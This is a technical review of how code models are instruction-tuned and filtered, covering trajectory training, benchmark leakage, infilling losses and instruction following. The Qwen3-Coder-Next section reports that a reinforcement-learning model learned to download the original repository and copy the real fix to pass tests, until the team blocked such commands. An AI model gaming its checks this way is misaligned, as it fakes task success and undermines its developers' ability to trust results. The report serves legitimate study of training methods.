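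Some developers now train models on code changes before instruction tuning, when they can use far more of them. *Seed-Coder*'s pretraining data includes about 100 billion tokens of commits, roughly 45,000 times as many tokens as in OctoCoder's entire tuning run. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes mid-training on about three million filtered pull requests.

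## Filtering examples and tuning for coding agents

All the methods described so far for collecting tuning data produce some bad examples, such as a teacher model's wrong answer or a commit message that mentions only half the change. Examples are easy to generate, so developers often make far more than they need and choose among them. Choosing is harder for coding agents, because a single example can record dozens of steps, and the result can be correct even when the steps were poor.

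### What makes an example worth keeping

Developers mostly look for four properties in an example. The answer should be correct, which for code usually means that it passes tests, and it should fit the request. The task should be hard enough for the model to learn from and different from the other tasks in the set.

*How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* selects training examples for correctness, difficulty and variety. To estimate correctness, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write 12 tests for each example, then counted how many the answer passed. They scored difficulty with a model that predicts how many rounds of WizardCoder-style rewriting a task has been through. For variety, they skipped any example whose instruction was too close in meaning to one they had already chosen.

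Llama-3-8B scored 11.5% on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench after tuning on 40,000 examples chosen at random from a pool of 336,000. Choosing them by difficulty and test results raised the score to 15.0%, and the variety rule raised it to 16.5%. With 80,000 examples, the variety rule made no difference to the overall score, perhaps because a larger selection is already varied.

Generated tests can be wrong, and they can't assess an explanation. In *RefineCoder*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore ranked answers with a judge model that compared them in pairs, and added a point if the code ran. The model being trained wrote five new answers to each request. If one ranked above the existing answer, it took that answer's place. Otherwise the example became a correction exercise containing the model's best attempt, a critique of it and the existing answer.

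Three rounds of this raised the average scores of two small models by 2.4 and 3.0 points. One of them, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was trained on 20,000 examples and matched the average score of Qwen's own tuned version, which had been trained on millions.

### Checking the request against the answer

A common way to score an example is to measure how well a model predicts the answer from the request. But a low probability is ambiguous, because the task may be hard or the answer may be nonsense. Lei and colleagues reversed the direction and measured how much the answer helps a model predict the request:

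RMI = (average loss on the request alone) − (average loss on the request, given the answer)

Both terms are averages per token. The score, called reverse mutual information, is high when the answer makes the request much easier to predict. The greeting "Hi!" with its incoherent reply scored −0.13, meaning the reply made the greeting slightly harder to predict. The request about a "gritty sulla matrix" scored 3.37 because the answer repeated the invented phrase. Very high scores, like very low ones, can therefore indicate a bad example.

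Lei and colleagues compared scores only among requests that were about equally predictable on their own. They then tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on different quarters of about 310,000 machine-written examples.

| Tuning data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 78.05% | 71.69% |
| Random quarter | 73.78% | 68.52% |
| Quarter with the lowest RMI | 72.56% | 65.34% |
| Quarter just above the median | 77.44% | 71.43% |
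| Quarter with the highest RMI | 73.17% | 70.11% |
| Quarter chosen by disagreement between two models | 77.44% | 71.43% |

The last row is QAQ, their final method. It keeps examples that a strong model ranks much higher than a weak model does, on the theory that these are sound but not trivial. That theory is doubtful, because the method worked just as well when the "weak" model was better at code than the "strong" one.

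In a single run, QAQ's advantage over random selection on HumanEval was six problems. On a second dataset, a random quarter of the data scored slightly higher than QAQ on HumanEval, although QAQ was 4.5 points ahead on MBPP. These results are stronger evidence for discarding both extremes than for any particular rule for choosing among the rest.

A much simpler measure may work too. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano compared four measures in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (October 2026): total length, the ratio of response length to prompt length, the rarity of the words in the response, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. For each measure, they sorted two general instruction datasets into thirds with equal numbers of tokens and trained two base models on each third, for a total of 48 runs.

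The length ratio was the most reliable predictor of low loss on held-out examples. It also explained much of the apparent value of similarity. When the team removed the examples with the highest ratios, the ranking by similarity changed a lot, but removing the most similar examples hardly changed the ranking by ratio. The ratio's predictive value makes sense if only response tokens count towards the loss, because a long prompt uses up the token budget without adding anything for the model to predict.

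However, none of the data was specifically about code, and each result comes from one run. The ratio could be a poor filter for code repair, where a good example may pair a long file with a two-line fix.

Developers can also select within an answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CODEBLOCK*, keep the whole response as context but apply the loss only where a mask m is 1:

L = − Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

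Here x is the request and yₜ is the response token at position t. Choosing the tokens that the model predicts worst works badly for code because it scatters the training signal. For instance, in `total = price * qty`, this method might select `qty` and leave out the multiplication sign. When the team instead selected complete pieces, such as a whole assignment or condition, with the same token budget, the average score was 11.7 points higher.

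The full method, which also favours lines whose values later lines depend on, used about 6.9% of response tokens and beat training on all of them in five model settings. At least one of the models was already tuned. Such a model can predict most of the answer accurately before this training starts, so it may gain little from the remaining tokens.

### Test problems in the training data

A filter also has to remove benchmark problems, or the tuned model may score well by remembering the answers. *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* measures this leakage with an index based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Each test problem's score is the largest share of its n-grams that appears in any single training example, and the index is the average of these scores over the benchmark.

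Most tuning sets had an index of around 5% for HumanEval. The researchers cleaned three sets with a higher index and tuned Llama-3-8B on the original and cleaned versions of each.

| Tuning set | Leakage index | Examples removed | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 8.9% → 4.8% | 0.7% | 61.0% → 59.1% | 13.5% → 12.3% |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 43.2% → 4.9% | 2.8% | 68.3% → 65.9% | 15.3% → 13.0% |
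| Code-Feedback | 30.5% → 4.6% | 3.4% | 64.0% → 56.7% | 13.8% → 14.8% |

Code-Feedback is the clearest case of leakage. After cleaning removed about 2,200 of its 66,000 examples, the model trained on it solved 12 fewer HumanEval problems but did slightly better on LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new problems. The Magicoder result is harder to interpret because the score fell about as much on LiveCodeBench as on HumanEval. Cleaning that set may have removed some useful examples along with the leaked ones.

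The Magicoder set consists of the 110,000 evolved examples that raised Magicoder's HumanEval score from 60.4% to 70.7%. *WaveCoder* (2023) had already reported serious leakage from HumanEval into this set, based on comparing the meaning of code rather than its text. Leakage may therefore account for part of Magicoder's gain.

Text matching misses reworded test problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem, whatever their wording. It found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of problems from the contest site CodeForces. Published cleaning methods removed at most 6.5% of these duplicates. *TRACER* (2026) describes a way to catch them by first restating the training and test tasks in a standard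 form.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as contamination. One of the duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of Python code is likely to contain. But when Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MBPP, accuracy rose by 2 points on that half and 7 points on the other. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the model had evidently learned what MBPP problems are like without becoming a better programmer in general.

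Leakage can also happen before tuning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) let four base models keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other HumanEval problems with their official solutions, including a misspelling of "example", and reproduced 96.3% of the benchmark this way. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, and the other two models stayed below 10%.

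When the researchers counted every reproduced problem as wrong, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%. That figure greatly underestimates its skill, because a model can often solve a problem it has also memorised. Still, if a base model already scores 100%, tuning can't raise the score.

Agents show signs of the same problem. When the researchers made small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks, following an earlier study, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, though the changes may also have made some tasks harder. Stronger evidence comes from a task that asked for a four-part harmony but gave no vocal ranges. The model still listed all four ranges that the hidden tests checked.

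### Training on an agent's trajectory

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on one task. For example, a user might report that a project's `longest_word` function returns the last word when several tie for longest. The agent searches for the function, opens the file, changes `>=` to `>`, runs the tests and reports back. The training software treats the parts of this record differently.

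| Part of the trajectory | Example | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The bug report | No |
| Agent's reasoning | A note that `>=` lets a later word replace the earlier one | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | The search, the edit and the test command | Yes |
| Tool results | The file's contents and the test output | No |
| Agent's final message | A short description of the fix | Yes |

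*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) writes a trajectory as a task d followed by responses y and tool results o. At each turn t, the model learns to predict its own response from everything before it:

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | d, y₁, o₁, …, yₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), summed over the turns

This is the ordinary tuning loss with the mask extended to cover tool results. The results have to stay in the context because the right edit depends on what the file contains. Training on them would teach the model to write test output itself instead of waiting for the real output.

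Developers usually have a teacher model attempt each task and keep the trajectories whose final code passes the tests. But the student model learns to imitate every step in those trajectories, including the useless ones. When the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B, 7.6% of the trajectories that passed used up all 100 allowed steps without finishing normally. In 6.8% of file views, the agent opened something it had already read. The teacher never passed the tests for 70.2% of the tasks, so these tasks produced no training examples.

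In *From Patches to Trajectories*, a group of models works backwards from the fix that the project's own developers wrote, listing what anyone would have to find out or build before making it. The teacher then works through the task without access to the fix. Software samples several versions of the next ten steps and keeps the shortest one that makes enough progress down the list. It can also replace a step with a better one, but only if the replacement mentions nothing the teacher has yet to discover.

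The researchers tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct resolved 39.6% of them after tuning on the trajectories kept by ordinary filtering and 50.4% after tuning on the new ones, at about 15% lower cost per task. When tuned on only as many new trajectories as ordinary filtering had kept, it resolved 42.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from having more trajectories, many of them on issues that the unaided teacher had failed to solve, and a smaller part came from cleaner steps.

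### The Qwen3-Coder-Next recipe

Qwen's March 2026 report on Qwen3-Coder-Next describes the same kind of training on a much larger scale. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. Qwen built two collections of more than 800,000 tasks each, all with tests.

Qwen built one collection from 807,693 tasks taken from GitHub pull requests. An agent set up a working copy of each project and wrote a script that had to distinguish the faulty version from the fixed one. For the other collection, Qwen used models and fixed rules to insert 851,898 bugs into working projects. It kept a bug only if adding it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. A model then wrote a matching bug report.

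Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted such tasks in six scaffolds, the programs that give an agent its tools. Qwen then removed failed tasks, malformed tool calls and trajectories without a proper ending, and used the rest in mid-training, before the tuning stage.

The tuning data came from Qwen's earlier collections, from trajectories that had passed their checks, and from questions and answers based on documentation. Qwen filtered the documentation-based answers for correctness and security. An agent acting as a user also ran the code or commands in a response and checked whether they moved the task forward. Unlike a fixed set of tests, this can catch an answer whose code is fine but whose installation command fails.

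For qualities that can't be checked by running code, Qwen sampled several responses to each request and had a judge model compare every pair. The judge used a checklist that included accuracy, usefulness and style, and its choices produced a ranking. Qwen reports that this made responses clearer and more consistent, but it gives no separate measurements for the simulated user, the judge or the security filter.

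From the tuned model, Qwen trained four specialists:

- The web development model trained on pages that had passed checks in a real browser, where one model judged screenshots and another clicked buttons and filled in forms.
- The user experience model practised the tool-call formats of many editors and command-line programs.
- The question-answering model used reinforcement learning on single requests, with tests that Qwen kept only if most independently written solutions agreed with them.
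- The software engineering model used reinforcement learning on whole repositories, with penalties for malformed tool calls and for not finishing.

Passing tests was an unreliable sign of success here too. As the software engineering model improved, it learned to download the original project and copy the real fix, so the Qwen team had to block any command that combined a repository link with a network tool.

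Finally, Qwen distilled the four specialists into the tuned model by training it to reproduce what they had learned. Users then need only one model, which Qwen says keeps the tuned model's ability to follow instructions.

### Tool-call formats and scaffolds

A coding agent acts by writing tool calls in a format that its scaffold can read, and a correct edit in the wrong format has no effect. One scaffold may require JSON, a data format in which every line break and quotation mark inside a piece of code needs a backslash. Another may require labelled sections that contain the code as it is.

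Qwen trained the model on 21 tool-call templates. In one experiment with the same amount of data and the same training settings, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates. The extra templates added no programming problems, so the model probably improved by using tools more reliably.

Skills also transferred poorly between scaffolds. More mid-training on trajectories from one scaffold kept improving results in that scaffold but helped much less in others. Trajectories from OpenHands, which is highly specialised for software tasks, helped little in SWE-agent, while transfer in the other direction was moderately successful. Scaffolds differ in their tools and workflows as well as their formats, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format.

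Qwen then measured how often ten models produced the exact format that each of five scaffolds required. The table shows five of the models, each with its worst and best scaffold.

| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0% | 84.0% | 49.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 100.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0% | 98.0% | 92.7% |
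| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest average of the ten and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest. GLM-4.7 got every call right in one scaffold and every call wrong in another, so a low score here doesn't mean that a model can't use tools. The benchmark is Qwen's own, and Qwen had used its in-house benchmarks to guide the training of the user experience model, so the test may have favoured Qwen's model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai (the developer of GLM) have since released newer models.

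Even the way software packs examples together can affect format. Many trajectories define the tools only once, at the beginning. If the software joins all documents into one long text and cuts it at fixed lengths, some training examples contain tool calls without the definitions. Qwen compared this with keeping documents whole unless they exceed the maximum length. Keeping documents whole reduced the share of empty answers in a simplified bug-fixing test from 38.94% to 25.01%.

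### A smaller recipe with a stronger teacher

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), published in November, relies on fewer and longer tasks. An agent receives a written specification and has to build an entire project from scratch, and the tests come from a real project. The researchers made 10,159 such tasks. They preferred tasks with a high value of

Q = A × C × S

Here A is 1 if the finished project passes all its tests and the empty starting folder scores zero, and 0 otherwise. C is the share of function pairs in which one function calls the other, directly or through other functions. S increases with the number of lines of code and the number of outside libraries. A construction agent revised each project, its specification and its tests for up to 12 rounds to raise Q.

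These measures estimate a task's difficulty without requiring a model to attempt it. S, the measure of size, did this reasonably well. The teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, fully solved the task in 23.0% of attempts on the fifth of tasks with the lowest S and in 13.4% of attempts on the fifth with the highest.

The final data contained 10,947 trajectories, with a median of 64 agent turns. The team used them to tune Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which could already work as an agent. Its score for building whole projects rose from 23.8% to 46.4%. Scores on four other benchmarks rose by 1.3 to 6.8 points, including an increase from 65.8% to 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Without the rounds of revision, the score for whole projects was 41.3%, so most of the improvement came from the basic tasks and the teacher's solutions.

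That SWE-bench score is close to the roughly 71% that Qwen3-Coder-Next reached in March with far more training on agent tasks. The two models started from different bases, and the newer recipe could use a much better teacher, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more efficient. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026, with the same study listing 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5.

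### What remains of a separate tuning stage

Code models used to first encounter requests with good answers during instruction tuning. In Qwen's recipe, the model has already trained on instructions and successful trajectories before that stage, and it learns much of how to write correct code afterward, through reinforcement learning.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work for another open model, Trinity Large. The developers added instruction data to a late phase of pretraining, in which the model learned to handle long texts. They then tuned it on a mixture in which recorded agent sessions made up a large share of the coding data, so that it would learn to edit, run and test code. A short period of reinforcement learning followed. Neither report includes a version of its model without the tuning stage, so that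 stage's contribution is unknown.

Instruction tuning still does some things that the stages before and after it do poorly, such as teaching the model to respond in a consistent way and covering requests that have no tests. Reinforcement learning also needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, and tuning on trajectories can produce one.

The results on trajectories also suggest that instruction tuning is no longer a single step, and that developers now use it at several points in training. Tuning on about 1,800 selected trajectories considerably improved Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and tuning on about 11,000 did the same for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, even though both models had already been through their developers' full training. The Qwen team also returned to training on examples when it distilled its specialist models into one.

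## What instruction tuning makes worse

Instruction tuning can weaken skills that a code model learned in pretraining. The clearest losses are in infilling. Most tuning examples pair a request with a complete answer, so they give the model no practice at filling a gap.

In June 2026, Chang and colleagues measured this cost, which they call the instruction-tuning tax. They compared base and tuned versions of the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families on three infilling benchmarks and two completion benchmarks, where a docstring describes the code to write. They used the models' own infilling markers and no chat template, so both versions received the same prompts.

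| Model | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM (infilling) | ClassEval, missing line | ClassEval, missing method | BigCodeBench (completion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 43.37 → 61.94 | 39.61 → 40.23 | 74.93 → 67.38 | 37.87 → 48.73 | 26.20 → 29.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.95 → 61.86 | 47.95 → 46.35 | 79.94 → 74.93 | 35.85 → 58.33 | 39.74 → 46.50 |
| Qwen 14B | 73.28 → 54.89 | 62.89 → 55.31 | 82.48 → 78.84 | 36.11 → 63.63 | 51.80 → 57.50 |
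| Qwen 32B | 72.99 → 70.28 | 69.70 → 57.38 | 84.16 → 80.09 | 54.79 → 59.59 | 54.60 → 59.90 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | unclear | 47.47 → 26.82 | 72.86 → 70.90 | 30.30 → 36.62 | 27.20 → 28.30 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | unclear | 60.32 → 23.57 | 78.29 → 77.51 | 47.47 → 57.82 | 38.50 → 41.10 |
| DeepSeek 33B | 67.95 → 70.57 | 64.26 → 11.02 | 79.90 → 79.47 | 56.56 → 60.35 | 47.00 → 49.40 |

After instruction tuning, every model improved at completion, but nearly all got worse at infilling. The contrast is sharpest in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which rose from 36.11% to 63.63% at writing missing ClassEval methods but fell from 73.28% to 54.89% on HumanEval Infilling.

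The study's HumanEval Infilling results for two models are inconsistent, so they don't show whether tuning helped or hurt. In the score table, the smallest DeepSeek model falls from 61.96% to 24.10% after tuning, a net loss of about 390 problems. In the problem-by-problem comparison, the same model gains 103 problems and loses 48. The two tables conflict in the same way for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. They agree exactly for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lost 200 problems and gained 10.

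### What the failed outputs contain

Chang and colleagues read 50 failed outputs per model and benchmark for the two mid-sized models. On HumanEval Infilling, redundant code accounted for 10% of the Qwen base model's failures and 48% of the tuned model's. For DeepSeek, the share rose from 42% to 94%. For example, a tuned model asked to fill the gap in the earlier `longest_word` function might write the two missing lines correctly and then begin another function.

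Redundant code doesn't explain every loss. On SAFIM, it accounted for 22% of Qwen's failures both before and after tuning. In filling in ClassEval's missing lines, more than 90% of failures were wrong code rather than redundant code, although the test requires an exact match, so it also rejects correct alternatives.

Some of the improvement in completion probably came from keeping to code rather than from better programming. Just over half of the Qwen base model's sampled failures on ClassEval methods contained irrelevant prose, compared with 6% after tuning.

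### Adding the tuning data in steps

To track the change, Chang and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on growing shares of Magicoder's 75,000 examples, and then on growing shares of its 110,000 evolved examples.

| Tuning data | HumanEval | DS-1000 | ClassEval methods | BigCodeBench completion | SAFIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35.85% | 39.74% | 47.95% |
| 5% of the first set | 81.7% | 12.70% | 50.51% | 38.00% | 46.50% |
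| All of the first set | 78.0% | 14.60% | 59.34% | 38.20% | 46.90% |
| First set and 20% of the second | 81.7% | 33.20% | 54.80% | 31.90% | 50.45% |
| Both sets | 81.7% | 37.90% | 59.34% | 27.90% | 45.25% |

The model reached its final HumanEval score after the first 5% of examples, about 3,750. Later data mostly raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. The second set of examples more than doubled the score on DS-1000, a collection of data-science questions from Stack Overflow, while the BigCodeBench completion score fell by ten points. The average over four benchmarks that use written requests rose from 51.19% during the first stage to 57.17% during the second, but nearly all of that rise came from DS-1000.

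The first row lacks HumanEval and DS-1000 scores because the team ran those benchmarks only in a chat template and didn't test the base model that way. We therefore can't tell how much of the 81.7% came from instruction tuning. The base model might have reached much of that score with a suitable prompt, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. The table does show that the other 95% of the first set didn't improve the HumanEval score.

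Small differences between checkpoints also mean little, because SAFIM scores in the second stage ranged from 37.44% to 50.93% with no steady trend. The drop in the BigCodeBench completion score isn't a general effect of tuning, since Qwen's own tuning raised the same base model's score from 39.74% to 46.50%.

### Why infilling suffers

One possible cause is forgetting. Tuning changes the parameters that store the infilling skill, and without infilling examples the loss doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at it. In the checkpoint experiment, though, average infilling scores fell by less than two points. The same base model lost nine points on HumanEval Infilling after Qwen's own tuning. Qwen's much larger dataset may have caused more forgetting, but Qwen hasn't published the data.

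Another cause is that the infilling markers go unused. A chat application wraps every request in a template that leaves no place for them, so the user has to describe the gap in words. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested three wordings of this request in *From Completion to Editing*. With the best one, the tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 38.5% on SAFIM, while its base version scored 70.0% with markers. Chang and colleagues gave the same tuned model the markers directly, and it scored 57.38%. Their base score was almost identical, so the two studies can reasonably be compared even if the teams processed outputs differently. The comparison suggests that more than half of the loss in chat came from the form of the request.

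The third cause is learned verbosity. Tuning rewards self-contained answers, which often repeat code already on the screen. *From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025) tested how much it helps to trim the output with software. The tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, asked in chat to supply one missing line, succeeded in 47.1% of cases. Trimming its output to a single line raised this only to 53.3%, so most failures had another cause.

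### Infilling as a chat request or an edit

The most direct remedy is to include infilling among the tuning examples. Ahmad and colleagues had a model split Python functions into a beginning, a middle and an end, which produced about a million requests with answers. Training on these raised the tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score on filling in single missing lines from 47.1% to 91.6% without any trimming.

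Trimming now lowered the score to 88.7%. In one case, the missing line started a loop over the digits of a number. The model wrote five lines that handled negative numbers separately and then started the loop. These lines fit the surrounding code, and cutting them to one would have broken a correct program. When the gap began or ended mid-line, however, the model still repeated nearby code, and removing the overlap raised its score from 34.2% to 43.0%. Ahmad and colleagues tested only infilling, so the effect of this training on other requests is unknown.

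Zhang and colleagues instead turned infilling into an edit. The prompt marks the gap with a comment. The model copies the lines it will change, including that comment, and then writes their replacement. For the `longest_word` function, it might copy the loop with its marked gap and then write the whole loop with the gap filled. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder base models on 20,000 such edits mixed with 60,000 ordinary coding requests, and named the resulting models SRI-Coder.

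| 32-billion-parameter model | Form of the task | SAFIM | CrossCodeEval | RepoEval | ExecRepoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Infilling markers | 70.0% | 57.1% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen's tuned version | Request in words | 38.5% | 23.4% | 31.1% | 43.6% |
| Qwen's tuned version | Edit | 54.4% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| SRI-Coder | Edit | 69.9% | 57.6% | 54.4% | 61.6% |

The edit format helped Qwen's tuned version without further training, which is good evidence that tuning hadn't erased the skill. SRI-Coder roughly matched the base model on SAFIM and CrossCodeEval and beat it on the other two benchmarks. But its skill depends heavily on the format, and it scored 9.8% on SAFIM when the team described the gap in words.

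An edit can also repair code next to the gap, which ordinary infilling can't do. When Zhang and colleagues planted errors within five lines of the gap, the base model never produced the correct result, because it couldn't change those lines, while SRI-Coder got 33.0% exactly right.

The team also trained versions of the model on the same 20,000 examples written as ordinary chat requests. Those versions got worse at general programming, while SRI-Coder kept its scores. The researchers suspect that training a model to answer requests with code fragments teaches it to write fragments elsewhere, whereas edits resemble the code changes in its pretraining data. In Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training, Qwen placed infilling markers inside the chat template in some examples and used edits in others. The edits worked better with equal amounts of data.

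### Adding an instruction to the infilling format

A developer may also want to tell an autocomplete tool what belongs in the gap. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, start from a base model and add an instruction to its infilling format. Their method, IFIM, minimises the loss

−log p(middle | prefix, suffix, instruction)

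The instruction has its own marker, so the model can tell it apart from ordinary comments. A developer might write `#! filter out negative numbers` in an editor, and the software would move that text into the instruction section.

The training data consists of about 123,000 code samples, each with one to three lines removed, and GPT-4.1's descriptions of the missing lines. The test sets are HumanEval functions without docstrings and code from real repositories. The table shows results with the instruction placed after the suffix.

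| Model | HumanEval gaps, with instruction | HumanEval gaps, without | Repository gaps, with instruction | Repository gaps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, base | 84.6% | 68.6% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, official tuned version | 39.4% | 29.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, IFIM | 92.3% | 78.2% | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 91.0% | 76.0% | 18.4% | 10.2% |
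| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, official tuned version | 21.8% | 20.8% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, IFIM | 95.8% | 76.3% | 20.3% | 13.3% |

IFIM made the models better at using instructions without making them worse at plain infilling. Giving the instruction a separate section seems to matter. When Sun and colleagues trained the models on the same instructions written as ordinary comments, scores on HumanEval gaps fell to 79.0% for DeepSeek and 88.5% for Qwen, below the base models' scores. The instruction's position matters too, as the Qwen model reached only 78.2% when the instruction came before the prefix.

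GPT-4.1 also drafted the test instructions, which may inflate IFIM's scores. The team therefore collected 100 "to do" comments that developers had replaced with code. On these, IFIM produced modest gains in textual similarity to the developer's own code, from 43.7 to 49.5 for DeepSeek and from 45.1 to 52.9 for Qwen, on a scale of 100. IFIM avoids the usual loss from instruction tuning rather than repairing it, because it produces a better autocomplete model, not one that can hold a conversation. A company that wants both autocomplete and chat would still need a second model or a format such as SRI-Coder's.

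### Step-by-step prompts

Tuning can also change how a model responds to a familiar prompt. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) put the comment "Think step by step before implementing" in front of HumanEval problems. The Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B base model's score rose from 9.8% to 23.2%, while the tuned version's fell from 64.6% to 49.4%.

The tuned model's answers grew from an average of 227 tokens to 339. The share that hit the 512-token limit before finishing any code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%, and all of those failed. The limit accounts for only about a third of the drop in the success rate. Among answers that fit within the limit, it still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%, so the prompt also made the code worse.

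The base model's gain is harder to interpret because fewer of its outputs hit the limit with the comment (38%) than without it (48%). The comment may have helped mainly by getting the model to reach an answer sooner, rather than by improving its reasoning.

The reversal is also limited to a small model. The comment changed the scores of the tuned Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters by −0.6 and +2.4 points, and neither change was statistically significant. It made no significant difference to DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, tuned or not. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that Qwen's tuning data contained more explanatory prose. The difference in answer length is consistent with this, since the tuned DeepSeek model's answers grew by only two tokens.

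### Less varied answers

Tuned models also give less varied answers to the same prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Across 15 tasks, the finished chat model retained 34% of the base model's variety and the finished reasoning model 38%. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone retained 93%.

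Researchers disagree about whether supervised tuning or preference training reduces variety more. *Mind the Gap* (2025) finds that preference training reduces it much more in two earlier OLMo models. Karouzos and colleagues found that in their reasoning model, supervised tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety and preference training only another 4%. They attribute the loss from supervised tuning to its data, which came from just two teacher models. The chat model started from that narrowed version, and supervised tuning on more varied sources brought its variety back up to 62% of the base level. Preference training then cut it to 39%. The order and sources of the data therefore seem to matter as much as the training method.

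*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separates the effect of instruction tuning from that of extra training. Jang, Kim and Lee asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, then measured the gap between the requested and actual frequencies on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). Qwen2.5's base model scored 0.203. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, scored 0.168, whereas the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.540. Although the task isn't programming, the results suggest that further training on code doesn't narrow a model's choices the way instruction tuning does.

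For code, much of the lost variety is in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounts for less than 10% of the lost variety on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP. A developer who asks only once loses little and gains reliability. Variety matters more when software generates many programs and keeps one that passes the tests. With one attempt per HumanEval problem, the Olmo reasoning model beat the chat model 87.7% to 81.2%, but with 16 attempts it trailed 95.7% to 98.2%. The second gap is only about four problems, and some of the tuning data overlaps with HumanEval. Even so, Qwen limits synthetic data in mid-training, partly because too much of it can make a model's responses less diverse.

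## Which instructions a tuned model obeys

A program can pass every test and still not be what the developer asked for. Suppose the request for the longest word in a list ends with "Use a plain loop, and don't add comments." A model might answer:

```python
def longest_word(words):
    # max returns the earliest of several equally long words
    return max(words, key=len)
```

The function is correct, but it ignores both added instructions. Such instructions can concern style, which library to use, how much of a file to change, how long the answer should be, or what the model must not do. Answers that violate them also get into tuning data, because a filter that keeps every answer that passes its tests will keep ones like this. Training on these answers teaches the model to ignore part of the request.

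### Instructions written by working developers

For *CodeAlignBench*, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) collected the instructions developers give for changing code that is already correct. Thirty developers, ten each for Python, Java and JavaScript, compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. For each pair, they chose the solution they preferred and wrote instructions for turning the other into it. Five tasks appeared twice, and the team excluded anyone whose preferences were inconsistent. After ambiguous, contradictory and overly specific instructions were manually removed, 228 remained, such as "Avoid using recursion" and "Use a dictionary for mapping."

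The benchmark attaches these instructions to contest problems, after checking that each one applies to a solution a model has already written. The model under test receives the instruction either with the problem at the start or with the earlier solution as a follow-up. Fixed rules or a judge model then check whether the new code complies. The judge model's verdicts matched human verdicts in 26 of 30 cases checked.

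| Model | Python, at the start → as a follow-up | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% → 90% | 65% → 93% | 71% → 92% |
| o3-mini | 70% → 93% | 62% → 89% | 64% → 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% → 88% | 66% → 79% | 64% → 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% → 83% | 72% → 83% | 53% → 82% |
| GPT-4o | 51% → 83% | 54% → 74% | 52% → 79% |

In every language, all ten models followed more instructions when they were given as follow-ups than when they were given with the original problem. Part of the gap may come from the test design, because a follow-up always refers to code that the instruction fits, whereas a model starting from scratch may write a program to which the instruction hardly applies. But the follow-up scores show that the models could carry out most of these instructions, and were less reliable when they also had to solve the problem.

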